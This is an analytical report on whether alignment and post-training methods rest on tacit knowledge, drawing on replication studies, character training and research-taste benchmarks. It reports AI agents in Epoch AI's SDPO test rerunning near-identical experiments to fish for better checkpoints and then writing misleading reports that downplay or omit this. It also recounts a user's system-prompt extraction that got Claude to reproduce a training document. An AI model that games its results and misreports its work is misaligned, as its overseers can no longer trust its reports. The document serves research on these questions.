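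Luck is a common reason that a team fails to reproduce its own result with an AI model. If a training run has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the published score, a team that tries five random seeds has a 67 per cent chance of reaching it at least once. If the team later tries one new seed, it has an 80 per cent chance of failing, even with complete files and the same staff. The team may also have lost a setting or updated its software. It should rerun the original files several times before anyone concludes that a skill has been lost.

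### Epoch AI's rediscovery test

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could rediscover a training method they had not seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO is a post-training technique for improving a model's abilities in areas such as coding and mathematics. Owen and Bye (2026) summarise the results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

In these areas, reinforcement learning usually gives the model a single score for each attempt, even when an error message explains what went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, describes how to turn such feedback into a much more detailed training signal. The model acts as its own teacher, so the method needs no separate reward model.

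Epoch AI asked two AI agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one specialised processor for 3,000 hours, which cost thousands of dollars. The agents had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next, all without internet access. Epoch AI then compared their improvements with those in the SDPO paper, which neither model had seen.

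Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of it, but made training much slower. The figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch AI compared scores after similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the method. Sol also seemed to have copied earlier methods rather than invented one. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

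The agents' reports were misleading. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up omitted its own repeats. If Epoch AI had not checked, it might have credited the agents with rediscovering more than they had. Claims by people to have matched a laboratory's secret method need the same scrutiny.

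Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, though it didn't credit the earlier work. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these agents matched the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that agents have trouble both inventing ideas and carrying them out.

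SDPO's developers had published a paper about it with a link to public code, so they could clearly write down a great deal about the method. The agents' failure to rediscover SDPO is therefore not evidence that it depends on tacit knowledge. The agents missed an idea that other people had already explained, and outsiders who fail to rediscover a laboratory's unpublished method may be in the same position. If the agents had succeeded, that would have shown only that an agent could obtain the method.

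Fable 5's run with the paper comes closer to testing tacitness, because it resembles the condition in which teams have only the paper. But the paper may have omitted settings, the method may need practised judgement, or the agent may have been bad at running experiments. Owen and Bye's explanation is plausible, especially since Fable 5.1 abandoned a method known to work. Epoch AI can't confirm it from this test, however, because it didn't compare this run with one in which the agent could also question SDPO's developers or search their files. The experiment covered only one method, and Owen and Bye note that agents are improving quickly.

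As newer models learn from newer papers, it becomes harder to find a method they haven't seen. One solution is to use unpublished research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both of the agents' results. Using unpublished papers keeps agents from relying on memory, but success then depends on the authors' opinion instead of a score fixed in advance.

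A more informative next step for SDPO would be to give several agents the paper and several others the paper with its public code, all on the same budget. If only the agents with the code succeeded, the paper had left out details that its developers had already written down in the code. If both groups failed, experienced human engineers could try using the same code. Their success would suggest that the agents lacked an ability the engineers already had without learning it from SDPO's developers.

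## Alignment methods that were rebuilt, leaked or released

Outsiders have already tried to copy several laboratories' post-training methods. One team had the original code and data, another had only a published account, and others had documents describing how a finished model should behave. The teams were not randomly assigned to these materials, so their results can't replace the experiment with four levels of help, but they do show which missing details outsiders could recover.

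### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarisation method

In 2020 OpenAI used RLHF to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. Other researchers later struggled to reproduce the RLHF behind OpenAI's general assistants. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, returned to summarisation because summaries are short, quick to generate and fairly easy to judge. PPO is proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had used.

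The team worked from OpenAI's data, its code and one of its trained models. They mention no help from OpenAI's researchers, so this is close to a case where outsiders get the files but can't ask the researchers questions or work with them.

The team trained three sizes of a public model, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model first learned from 116,722 posts with human-written summaries. A reward model then learned from 92,858 comparisons between summaries, and PPO trained the summariser across a million attempts. The team repeated the process with four random seeds. They used one learning rate, 0.000003, for every stage, whereas OpenAI had searched for a suitable one for each.

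GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model used as the judge, chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over the human ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. Larger models wrote better summaries, as OpenAI had reported. The two larger models beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released, though their size gave them an advantage. GPT-3.5 may also be biased towards long summaries, and PPO made the summaries longer, but PPO still improved them when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

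The smallest model was less reliable. Two of its runs earned high rewards, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time. The models had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Choosing a model by reward alone might therefore have meant keeping one of the worst.

### Sorting the missing details

Huang and colleagues list 25 details of the method. They don't sort the details by why outsiders lacked them, but they often say how they found a detail, which gives some indication of the reason. The last column below is therefore a judgement, and OpenAI's researchers might correct it.

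| Detail | How the team settled it | Probable kind |
|---|---|---|
| Going through the same posts about 8.6 times to reach a million attempts | Guessed, because a million is far more than 116,722 | Omitted |
| Giving a score of −1 to any summary that doesn't end properly | Inferred from the released model and an earlier OpenAI project | Omitted |
| How the batches of test comparisons differ from each other | Never settled | Omitted |
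| Using different markers for the end of a text and for empty space | Worked out what goes wrong otherwise | Unrecognised by many developers |
| Switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training | Followed earlier projects | Possibly unrecognised |
| The size of the reward model's random starting values | Followed OpenAI's code, which contradicts its paper | A misprint |

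Huang and colleagues had to infer the score of −1. They noticed that OpenAI's released model always finished its summaries within 48 tokens (words or parts of words), and suspected that OpenAI had let the model write 48 tokens every time, discarded everything after the end marker, and penalised any summary without one. The penalty matters because the reward model learns to score a summary only at its end marker, so its score for an unfinished summary is meaningless.

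Using the same marker for padding and for the end of a text looks harmless, but it can ruin a copy. Training software needs all the texts in a batch to be the same length, so it fills the space after short texts with a padding marker. Many developers use the end marker for this. The software ignores padding when it trains the model, so it also ignores the real endings, and the model may never learn to stop. A developer who had always done it this way would have no reason to ask OpenAI about it.

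Dropout causes a similar problem. PPO compares the probability of each token before and after an update. Dropout changes that probability at random even if the model hasn't changed, so the comparison is wrong from the start.

OpenAI had tried to disclose the starting values but described them incorrectly, so the misprint fits none of the usual categories. Following the paper literally would make the values about 45 times too small in a model whose internal layers are 2,048 numbers wide. Huang and colleagues call this a minor error, and readers with the code could correct it.

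OpenAI doesn't seem to have withheld any of the details, which is unsurprising given how much it had released. There is also no sign of strictly tacit knowledge that people could have learned only through contact with OpenAI. However, the team was experienced. Huang had helped compile a list of 37 PPO implementation details in 2022, and had since documented another of OpenAI's early RLHF projects. Beginners with the same files might have failed, so the method may still require skill, but people could acquire that skill without OpenAI's help.

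Open projects such as Tülu 3, Apertus and the Amazon recipe have since published much more than summaries. Developers can also start from a public training framework, a software package with the common algorithms built in, instead of writing PPO themselves.

### Matching DeepSeek's reasoning results

*DAPO*, a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua, describes an attempt to match DeepSeek's score of 47 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) with limited information. The team used the same 32-billion-parameter starting model as DeepSeek, Qwen2.5-32B, and knew the formula for DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

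GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares them with each other. In this case each group had 16 answers, and a correct answer earned 1 while a wrong one earned −1. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

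The team started with this basic version and added five techniques one after another.

| Technique added | What it changes | AIME score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30 | |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers that hit the length limit instead of marking them wrong | 36 | 6 |
| Clip-higher | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 | 2 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Increases the penalty gradually as an answer approaches the limit | 41 | 3 |
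| Token-level loss | Gives every token equal weight, instead of every answer | 42 | 1 |
| Dynamic sampling | Replaces questions that the model gets entirely right or entirely wrong | 50 | 8 |

Dynamic sampling keeps drawing questions until the batch is filled with ones that have mixed results. This helps because when all 16 answers to a question get the same reward, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. As the model improves, it gets more questions entirely right, so without this technique less of each batch would be useful.

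Clip-higher changes one number, the limit on how far training rewards an increase in a token's probability at each update. PPO and GRPO usually set this limit at 1.2 times the old probability to keep training stable. A token with a probability of 1 per cent can then rise to only about 1.2 per cent before the limit applies, while one at 90 per cent can rise to 100 per cent without reaching it. The model soon settles on a few familiar ways of answering. The team raised the limit to 1.28 times, which gives unlikely tokens slightly more room to rise.

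The gains depend on the order in which the team added the techniques, so dynamic sampling might have contributed less if it had come first. Some of the gains are also small for AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine smaller models 20 times each on this and two other mathematics tests, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs of the same model. The DAPO team averaged 32 runs. If their model's scores varied as much, the average would have a standard error of about 0.9 to 2.7 points.

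The rise from 30 to 50 is therefore much too large to be luck in the testing. The one-point gain from token-level loss could easily be luck, although the team also valued that technique for making training more stable. Even the 3-point lead over DeepSeek is uncertain. Repeating the test also doesn't show how much the score would vary if the team retrained the model.

The DAPO result is good evidence that outsiders could make up the shortfall without DeepSeek's help. All five techniques can be written as a few formulas, so none is strictly tacit. But this was a rediscovery, so it doesn't show what DeepSeek had left out. Even the questions may have been different, because the DAPO team assembled their own set of 17,000 and rewrote the answers as whole numbers so that software could check them reliably.

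Part of the team's work is harder to write down. They warn that changes that should help often don't, and advise watching several measurements during training. One is entropy, which is low when the model nearly always picks the same next token and high when it spreads its choices widely. *DAPO* recommends keeping entropy within "an appropriate range" and describes what goes wrong when it is too low or too high, but gives no numbers. An outsider might learn to judge this from a few annotated training logs, or might need practice.

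### Whether published tricks carry over

A published trick is less useful if it works only in the setting where its inventors tried it. In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues tested several parts of DAPO on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used both base models, which had received only their initial training, and post-trained versions.

Clip-higher made little difference to the base models and sometimes made them worse, but it helped the post-trained ones. The smaller post-trained model did best with an upper limit of 1.32 times the old probability, the highest Liu and colleagues tried, while the larger one did best with DAPO's limit of 1.28. Token-level loss helped the base models, but post-trained models usually did better when every answer had equal weight.

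Overlong filtering worked well when answers could be up to about 8,000 tokens long but gave little benefit at 20,000. *DAPO*, however, reported a gain of 6 points from it with a limit of about 20,000. *DAPO* also reported a gain from clip-higher on a base model. Both studies could be right, since they used different models, training questions and starting points. But a team that used one study's settings under the other's conditions could easily fail to get the same gains.

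Liu and colleagues then combined token-level loss with a change to the GRPO formula, which still subtracted each group's mean but now divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. These two techniques alone beat the full DAPO method on both base models. The comparison is limited because all the models came from the Qwen3 family and were much smaller than the one DAPO's inventors had used. Liu and colleagues also didn't test dynamic sampling separately, although it had given the largest gain.

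The tricks spread very quickly as code. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) traced reinforcement learning methods through seven public training frameworks. One framework added clip-higher a day after the DAPO paper appeared, and all seven now include it. Six include dynamic sampling. Token-level loss and DAPO's treatment of overlong answers each appear in five.

Of 1,598 papers between January 2025 and June 2026 that proposed a general training method, only 37 had their method included in at least one framework. These 37 were no more likely than a sample of the others to have public training code (44 per cent in both groups), but they were more likely to involve training a model of at least 30 billion parameters (41 per cent against 10 per cent).

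Inclusion shows that a method is available but doesn't show that it works for everyone. Pan also read reports on 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. The developers of only one model reported using clip-higher, and those of another, MiniMax-M1, tried it and dropped it. The developers of three models reported using token-level loss. Some of the other developers may have used these techniques without mentioning them, and a few of the models came out too early to benefit from them.

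Frameworks can also hide details from their users. For example, software can miscalculate how the penalty for straying from the starting model should affect training. In June 2025 a developer of NeMo-RL, one of the seven frameworks, added a published correction to the code, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later another fix made the corrected calculation standard in every run that uses the penalty. Someone who copied a recipe exactly but used a newer version of the software might therefore get a slightly different method.

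Liu and colleagues have written down some of the experience used to choose tricks for a new model as rules, such as using token-level loss on base models. Diagnosing a failed run seems harder. Pan found 48 public discussions in which users of the frameworks reported a training failure, and 23 of the discussions described a collapse without naming a cause. These users had the complete source code of their framework, so secrecy probably didn't prevent them from finding the cause.

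### A character document extracted from Claude

A laboratory that trains a model's character has to decide what good character is. Anthropic put much of its thinking about this into a document that it used to train Claude Opus 4.5. The public learned of the document in late 2025, when a user named Richard Weiss got the model to reproduce it.

Weiss was trying to extract the model's system prompt when a section called "soul_overview" appeared. Willison (2025) writes in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that models often invent such things, so Weiss regenerated the response 10 times. The only difference was one missing parenthetical remark. Weiss then recovered about 14,000 tokens. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* reports that Amanda Askell, an ethicist at Anthropic, confirmed that the document was real and that the company had used it in training.

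Anthropic's model had apparently memorised the text during training, so anyone who knew how to prompt it could get a copy without stealing a file or breaking a confidentiality agreement. Companies that train models on secret documents may find it hard to keep those documents secret.

Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new constitution* that the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 is over 35,000 tokens long. Since Anthropic could write it down, the document was never tacit knowledge. Before the leak, Anthropic was either withholding it or did not yet have it ready to publish.

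Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the announcement that accompanied it, gives only an outline of the rest of the training method.

| Part of the method | What the announcement discloses | What an outsider would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | The full constitution, with reasons | Any extra guidelines, for example on medical advice |
| Data | Claude writes material about the constitution, relevant conversations and suitable answers | The data, the instructions for writing it, and the amounts |
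| Grading | Claude ranks possible answers | The grader's instructions and how often it makes mistakes |
| Selection | Nothing specific | How Anthropic filters the data and chooses between training runs |

Anthropic could presumably write down most of the missing items. In the announcement, it promises further material to help with training and evaluation, so some of the items may only be delayed. It doesn't say which, and an outsider can't tell whether it is withholding the rest.

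The missing grading instructions matter more because Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgement to strict rules in *Claude's Constitution*. They give the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this isn't in the person's interest. The model may conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people, and behave worse elsewhere. A grader therefore has to recognise when a sensible-looking answer teaches the wrong lesson. The constitution explains this danger, but a team training another model would also need a way to detect it.

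### How much the document supplies

In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published what they describe as the first open method for training a model's character. They gave 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately harmful ones, to three models from different companies, each with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Each character had a constitution of about 10 first-person sentences. The humorous character's constitution, for example, includes a statement that the model isn't afraid to tease people gently.

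The training has two stages, distillation and introspection. In distillation, a larger model is given the constitution and answers questions in character. The model in training answers the same questions without the constitution, then learns to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. In introspection, the partly trained model writes 10,000 descriptions of its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, then trains on all of this text.

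Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly the trained model kept to each character. They showed it an answer the original model had given in its usual manner, then prompted it with "Tell me more". A separate program tried to identify the character from the reply. The scores below are averages over all 11 characters, and a score of 1 would mean the program was always right.

| Model | Distillation only | With introspection |
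|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The constitutions are the same in both columns, so they can't explain the difference. Another language model judged the answers more coherent after introspection than after distillation alone in 75 to 88 per cent of comparisons. When Maiya and colleagues described the character in the system prompt instead of training the model, it often dropped the character as soon as someone told it to stop role-playing.

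However, the documents strongly influenced which character emerged. Maiya and colleagues ranked about 150 traits, such as being supportive or pedantic, by how much each of three models tended to express them. The average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. All three models learned from example answers written by the same larger model, which may explain some of the similarity.

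Even a short constitution can reflect a lot of experimentation. Maiya and colleagues revised theirs after seeing how early models turned out. Anthropic's text may similarly include wording that its researchers chose because it worked on Claude, and that might work less well on another model. An outsider who reads the final version doesn't learn which earlier versions failed.

One of the four authors, Evan Hubinger, works at Anthropic, so this isn't a clear example of a team succeeding without contact with the lab. He may have known which approaches were promising even if he disclosed nothing confidential. Maiya and colleagues also didn't try to reproduce Claude. They wrote their own constitutions and used programs rather than people to evaluate most of the results. But they released their code, data and models, so other teams can check without their help whether the method works.

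The more recent *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) follows Anthropic's outline more closely. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution. They began with invented documents describing the constitution's rules in various settings. The model then answered questions to which a rule applied, with the constitution in its prompt. The researchers kept only the answers and reasoning that were consistent with the constitution, and trained the model to produce them without the constitution in its prompt. Finally, they used 60 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a judge checked each answer against the constitution.

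Claude models wrote the documents and the questions, and another Claude model was the judge. An outside team can therefore use some of Anthropic's judgement without understanding it. However, the judge may differ from the one Anthropic uses in training, and its mistakes will affect the new model.

No published study appears to have trained another company's model on Anthropic's full constitution and compared the result with Claude. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of Claude's character comes from the text. Evidence from small models suggests that a constitution largely determines what the character is like, and that the training procedure determines how well it holds up under pressure.

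In a fair test, several teams would get the same model and the constitution, and some would also get Anthropic's data and grading instructions. The leak revealed one document and none of the data, so it wasn't such a test.

### From small models to the largest

Outsiders succeeded most clearly with OpenAI's summarisation method, where they had the files and could repeat the original finding about model size. They matched DeepSeek's score, but probably by a different method. For character training, they have built methods that work on small models, but nobody has shown that these reproduce Claude. None of the failures is good evidence of strictly tacit knowledge, because the outsiders always lacked something that the laboratory could have written down.

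These successes are weaker evidence about the largest models, partly because a method can behave differently as models grow. Size sometimes helps, as when the settings that ruined two runs of OpenAI's summarisation method at 1 billion parameters worked well at 6.9 billion. But it can also bring new problems. Many of the largest models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network handles each token. Small changes during training can send tokens to different parts and make the training unstable. A team that had trained only small models without this design would not have seen this instability.

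Developers often use one program to generate answers quickly and another to train on them, and training can fail because the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Of the 48 training failures that Pan found in public discussions, 12 involved this mismatch, more than any other named cause. Six of the seven frameworks include at least one published remedy, but most remedies appeared only after people had run into the problem.

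Trial and error is also harder with large models. Huang and colleagues could train every model with four seeds and study the runs that failed. Few teams could afford to do this with a model a hundred times larger, so teams training large models depend more on other people's records or on engineers who have trained such models before. But those records are limited. Seven of the 13 large-model reports Pan read describe training on in-house systems, and OpenAI's report on its gpt-oss models gives no details of the reinforcement learning methods Pan was looking for.

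Some evidence suggests that public knowledge is enough even at this size. The developers of GLM-4.5, with 355 billion parameters, and Ring-1T, with a trillion, used public frameworks for reinforcement learning. Anyone can download the same software, but it doesn't include whatever those developers had learned from earlier runs.

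## Research judgement and the training of alignment researchers

Few teams can do much trial and error with the largest models, so a great deal depends on which experiments they choose. Research judgement, which researchers often call taste, is the ability to tell which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results are worth believing. It is the strongest candidate for strictly tacit knowledge in alignment, because a beginner who has all of an expert's files may still pick a hopeless project.

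### Why judgement might or might not be tacit

Experienced researchers often judge a proposal before they can give their reasons, and those reasons may not help anyone else judge the next one. For example, telling someone that a proposal is "too vague" doesn't help if they can't tell how much vagueness is acceptable. People also tend to learn judgement by working beside someone who has it, as the Glasgow sapphire group learned patience from its Russian visitor.

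Much of what a mentor knows may be a memory of failed experiments. A mentor who warns a student off a method may have tried it two years earlier and never published the result. The warning can feel like intuition, especially if the mentor has forgotten the details, but somebody could have written the result down. Liu and colleagues argue that papers also leave out what researchers rejected, revised or approved along the way, which could be used to teach judgement. They analysed 24,008 attempts by AI agents at research engineering tasks and found that failed attempts accounted for 90.2 per cent of the money spent. Better records would not have prevented all of these failures, since agents also make ordinary mistakes, but a researcher who already knew which approaches had failed would seem to have excellent judgement.

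If research judgement is mostly memory of past failures, a beginner with the mentor's complete record of failures should soon choose almost as well as the mentor. If it is strictly tacit, the record will help much less than practice. Experts may also simply disagree, in which case they have less shared judgement to pass on than their confidence suggests.

### How far experts agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often AI safety researchers agree about which ideas are good. They started with 93 research proposals by staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals to answer 45 of the questions.

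Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them scored each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair. Guessing would produce a match about half the time.

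| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion (%) | Agreement after discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 |
| All | 53 | 49 |

These figures count against the view that experts share a judgement they can't explain, since on most proposals they hardly shared one. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when researchers had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident. Two researchers talking each other into the same opinion doesn't explain the 68 per cent, because their judgements were compared with those of researchers who took no part in that discussion.

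The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these verdicts 77 per cent of the time, but this figure is for unusually clear cases.

They also recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. The last column below is an interpretation and not one of their findings.

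| Reason for disagreement | Share (%) | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17 | Reading it again |
| Both found the text confusing | 6 | Clearer writing |
| It was unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5 | Clearer instructions |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9 | A reference |
| They had different expectations, such as how widely a technique would work | 23 | Results, or a record of past ones |
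| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21 | Perhaps nothing, because this is partly a matter of values |
| Other reasons | 19 | |

The first four reasons account for 37 per cent of the disagreements, and none of them requires tacit knowledge. Unrecorded experience is most likely to matter where researchers had different expectations, since someone who has watched a technique fail will probably expect it to fail again. The researchers could state most of these reasons, which suggests that they can put much of their judgement into words. However, people sometimes give reasons that aren't the real ones, like Polanyi's cyclist, who can balance but explains it wrongly.

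The benchmark measures researchers' opinions of the 135 proposals, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing. A commenter on the LessWrong post that announced *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A mentor choosing a four-month project would probably take longer to decide.

### What the models' scores show

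Claude Fable 5, the best model Baig and colleagues tested, agreed with the experts on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs. Because there were so few pairs, the 95 per cent range is wide, from about 50 to 70 per cent. The other models scored as low as 41 per cent, and none did clearly better than guessing.

Some of the models' errors had simpler causes than a lack of expert knowledge that can't be learned from text. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

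On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent. If this comes from the same runs as its overall score of 60 per cent, the model was right on only 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Deleting a paragraph from the prompt can't have given the models any tacit knowledge, so at least part of their poor performance had a cause other than a lack of tacit knowledge.

The comparison also favoured the people, because only they could discuss the proposals. In the comments on LessWrong, one of the benchmark's creators accepted that it would be more precise to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

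The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* (2026) that once a shortcut is removed, scores on the benchmark have been falling over time, especially for OpenAI's models, which have dropped below chance. This is odd if the benchmark measures a skill that models lack, because a model with no relevant knowledge should score about 50 per cent. A score well below that would mean the model consistently prefers what the experts reject. With 92 pairs, luck is an unlikely explanation only for scores below about 40 per cent.

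Mowshowitz suggests that the decline may reflect a different philosophy of research. This fits the finding that the experts often disagreed with each other about how to weigh importance against novelty. If so, a low score shows that a model's judgements differ from those of ten experts, who may be wrong.

As in Epoch AI's rediscovery test, a model's failure doesn't prove that the missing knowledge is tacit, because the model may be bad at using the information it has. Baig and colleagues gave some models examples of the researchers' earlier verdicts, much as the invented team might give outsiders a file of refusals. Some models improved and others didn't. The models often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A better model, or a person, might learn more from the same examples.

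### When a score replaces judgement

AI agents do much better when they can measure success. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly proposed and tested methods for fixing ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

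Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 20 per cent for the researchers. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point didn't improve their results. In an earlier project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, 2026).

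These successes are compatible with the poor scores on TASTE. An agent that can test its ideas can afford to be wrong about most of them. If each idea has a probability $q$ of working, and the agent tests $n$ independent ideas, the chance that at least one works is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

Suppose an expert has time to test three ideas, each with a 30 per cent chance of working. The expert has a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. An agent whose ideas work only 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance if it can test 50. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the test reliably identifies a good idea. Someone reading a TASTE proposal has no such test and has to judge the idea from the text alone.

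The agents' advantage over the 28 researchers may therefore come partly from having more attempts. Eight hours leaves a person little time to train models and learn from the results. The comparison doesn't show that the agents' first ideas were better.

But a large number of attempts isn't the whole explanation. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight research problems, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each participant decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Everyone had the same budget of 40 hours on one processor. Jaffe and Sherburn measured a model's skill by its compute multiplier,

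$$m = \frac{C_{\mathrm{expert}}}{C_{\mathrm{model}}}$$

where $C_{\mathrm{expert}}$ and $C_{\mathrm{model}}$ are the amounts of computing that the best expert and the model needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent range of 1.15 to 4.37. It needed less than half as much computing as the expert, so it was choosing its experiments well.

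Jaffe and Sherburn then hid the score on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never tried the version without scores, and they might have done worse too. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its prediction of the hidden test's contents. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data were often a poor guide to the real score.

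frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that agents can take over tasks measured by an easily checked number, but people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving and why. For example, it is hard to find a number that shows whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. The people who chose the deception test for Anthropic's agents had already judged whether it captured the kind of deception that matters, so the agents didn't have to.

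### Deciding which results to believe

In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, the experts were better than the models at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

A beginner could learn these experts' apparent feel for noise from a short instruction. If four runs of the same experiment score 60, 61, 63 and 64, their standard deviation is about 1.8 points, so a single run of a new method that scores one point above the average is very weak evidence of an improvement. This part of judgement doesn't take an apprenticeship to learn, and it is omitted knowledge if nobody tells the beginner.

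Written material also seems to convey some of the sense of what will work. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions, along with the earlier experiments and scores from the same project. They divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that project. Predicting no change in score gave an average error of 0.608, and random variation made an average error below about 0.211 impossible. The best models closed about half of that gap. The study didn't test the models without the earlier results, so it doesn't show how much those results helped.

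None of this covers how researchers choose problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn left out. The case for strictly tacit knowledge is still strongest there, partly because it can take years to find out whether a problem was worth choosing. The same delay makes it hard to tell whether an expert has good judgement or just strong opinions.

### What a trainee is missing

People who train alignment researchers need to know whether a trainee lacks tacit knowledge or information that a laboratory is withholding. Even a good mentor can't supply withheld information from outside the laboratory. The trainee needs access to it through a job there, a confidentiality agreement or the laboratory's decision to publish.

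To fill in an omitted detail, a trainee may need only the original code, a list of failed experiments or a reply to an email. A mentor who explains the same missing setting to every new student would save time by writing it down.

To acquire strictly tacit knowledge, trainees usually have to make decisions, see how they turn out and compare them with those of someone more experienced. Some may manage with practice alone, but they will probably take longer and won't always know which mistakes to learn from.

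Most trainees lack some secret information, some tacit knowledge and some research judgement. A student might need a threshold that was deliberately withheld to copy a method, and a setting left out of the paper to make the training stable. Even with both, the student might not know which follow-up experiment to run.

### Fellowships, mentoring programmes and secondments

Baig and colleagues used 93 proposals from Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in AI safety research where full-time researchers pitch projects to the fellows. Each proposal is about 700 words and describes work for one or two people with up to $15,000 of computing a month. Many concern ways to keep a model safe even if it works against its developers, or involve deliberately building misaligned models to study.

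A fellow can therefore get computing power, advice and working contact. But fellows choose among ideas that an experienced researcher already thought worth pitching. This is sensible when they have only four months, though it gives them less practice at rejecting bad ideas. They might learn more about choosing problems if they also saw which proposals the researchers discarded and why.

The programme's published results include TASTE. Baig was a fellow, and the other two authors work at Anthropic. Wen and colleagues also did part of their research through the programme. These papers show that fellows can contribute to serious research alongside laboratory staff. They don't show whether the fellows' judgement improved, because the programme selects promising people and gives them resources they might have used well anyway.

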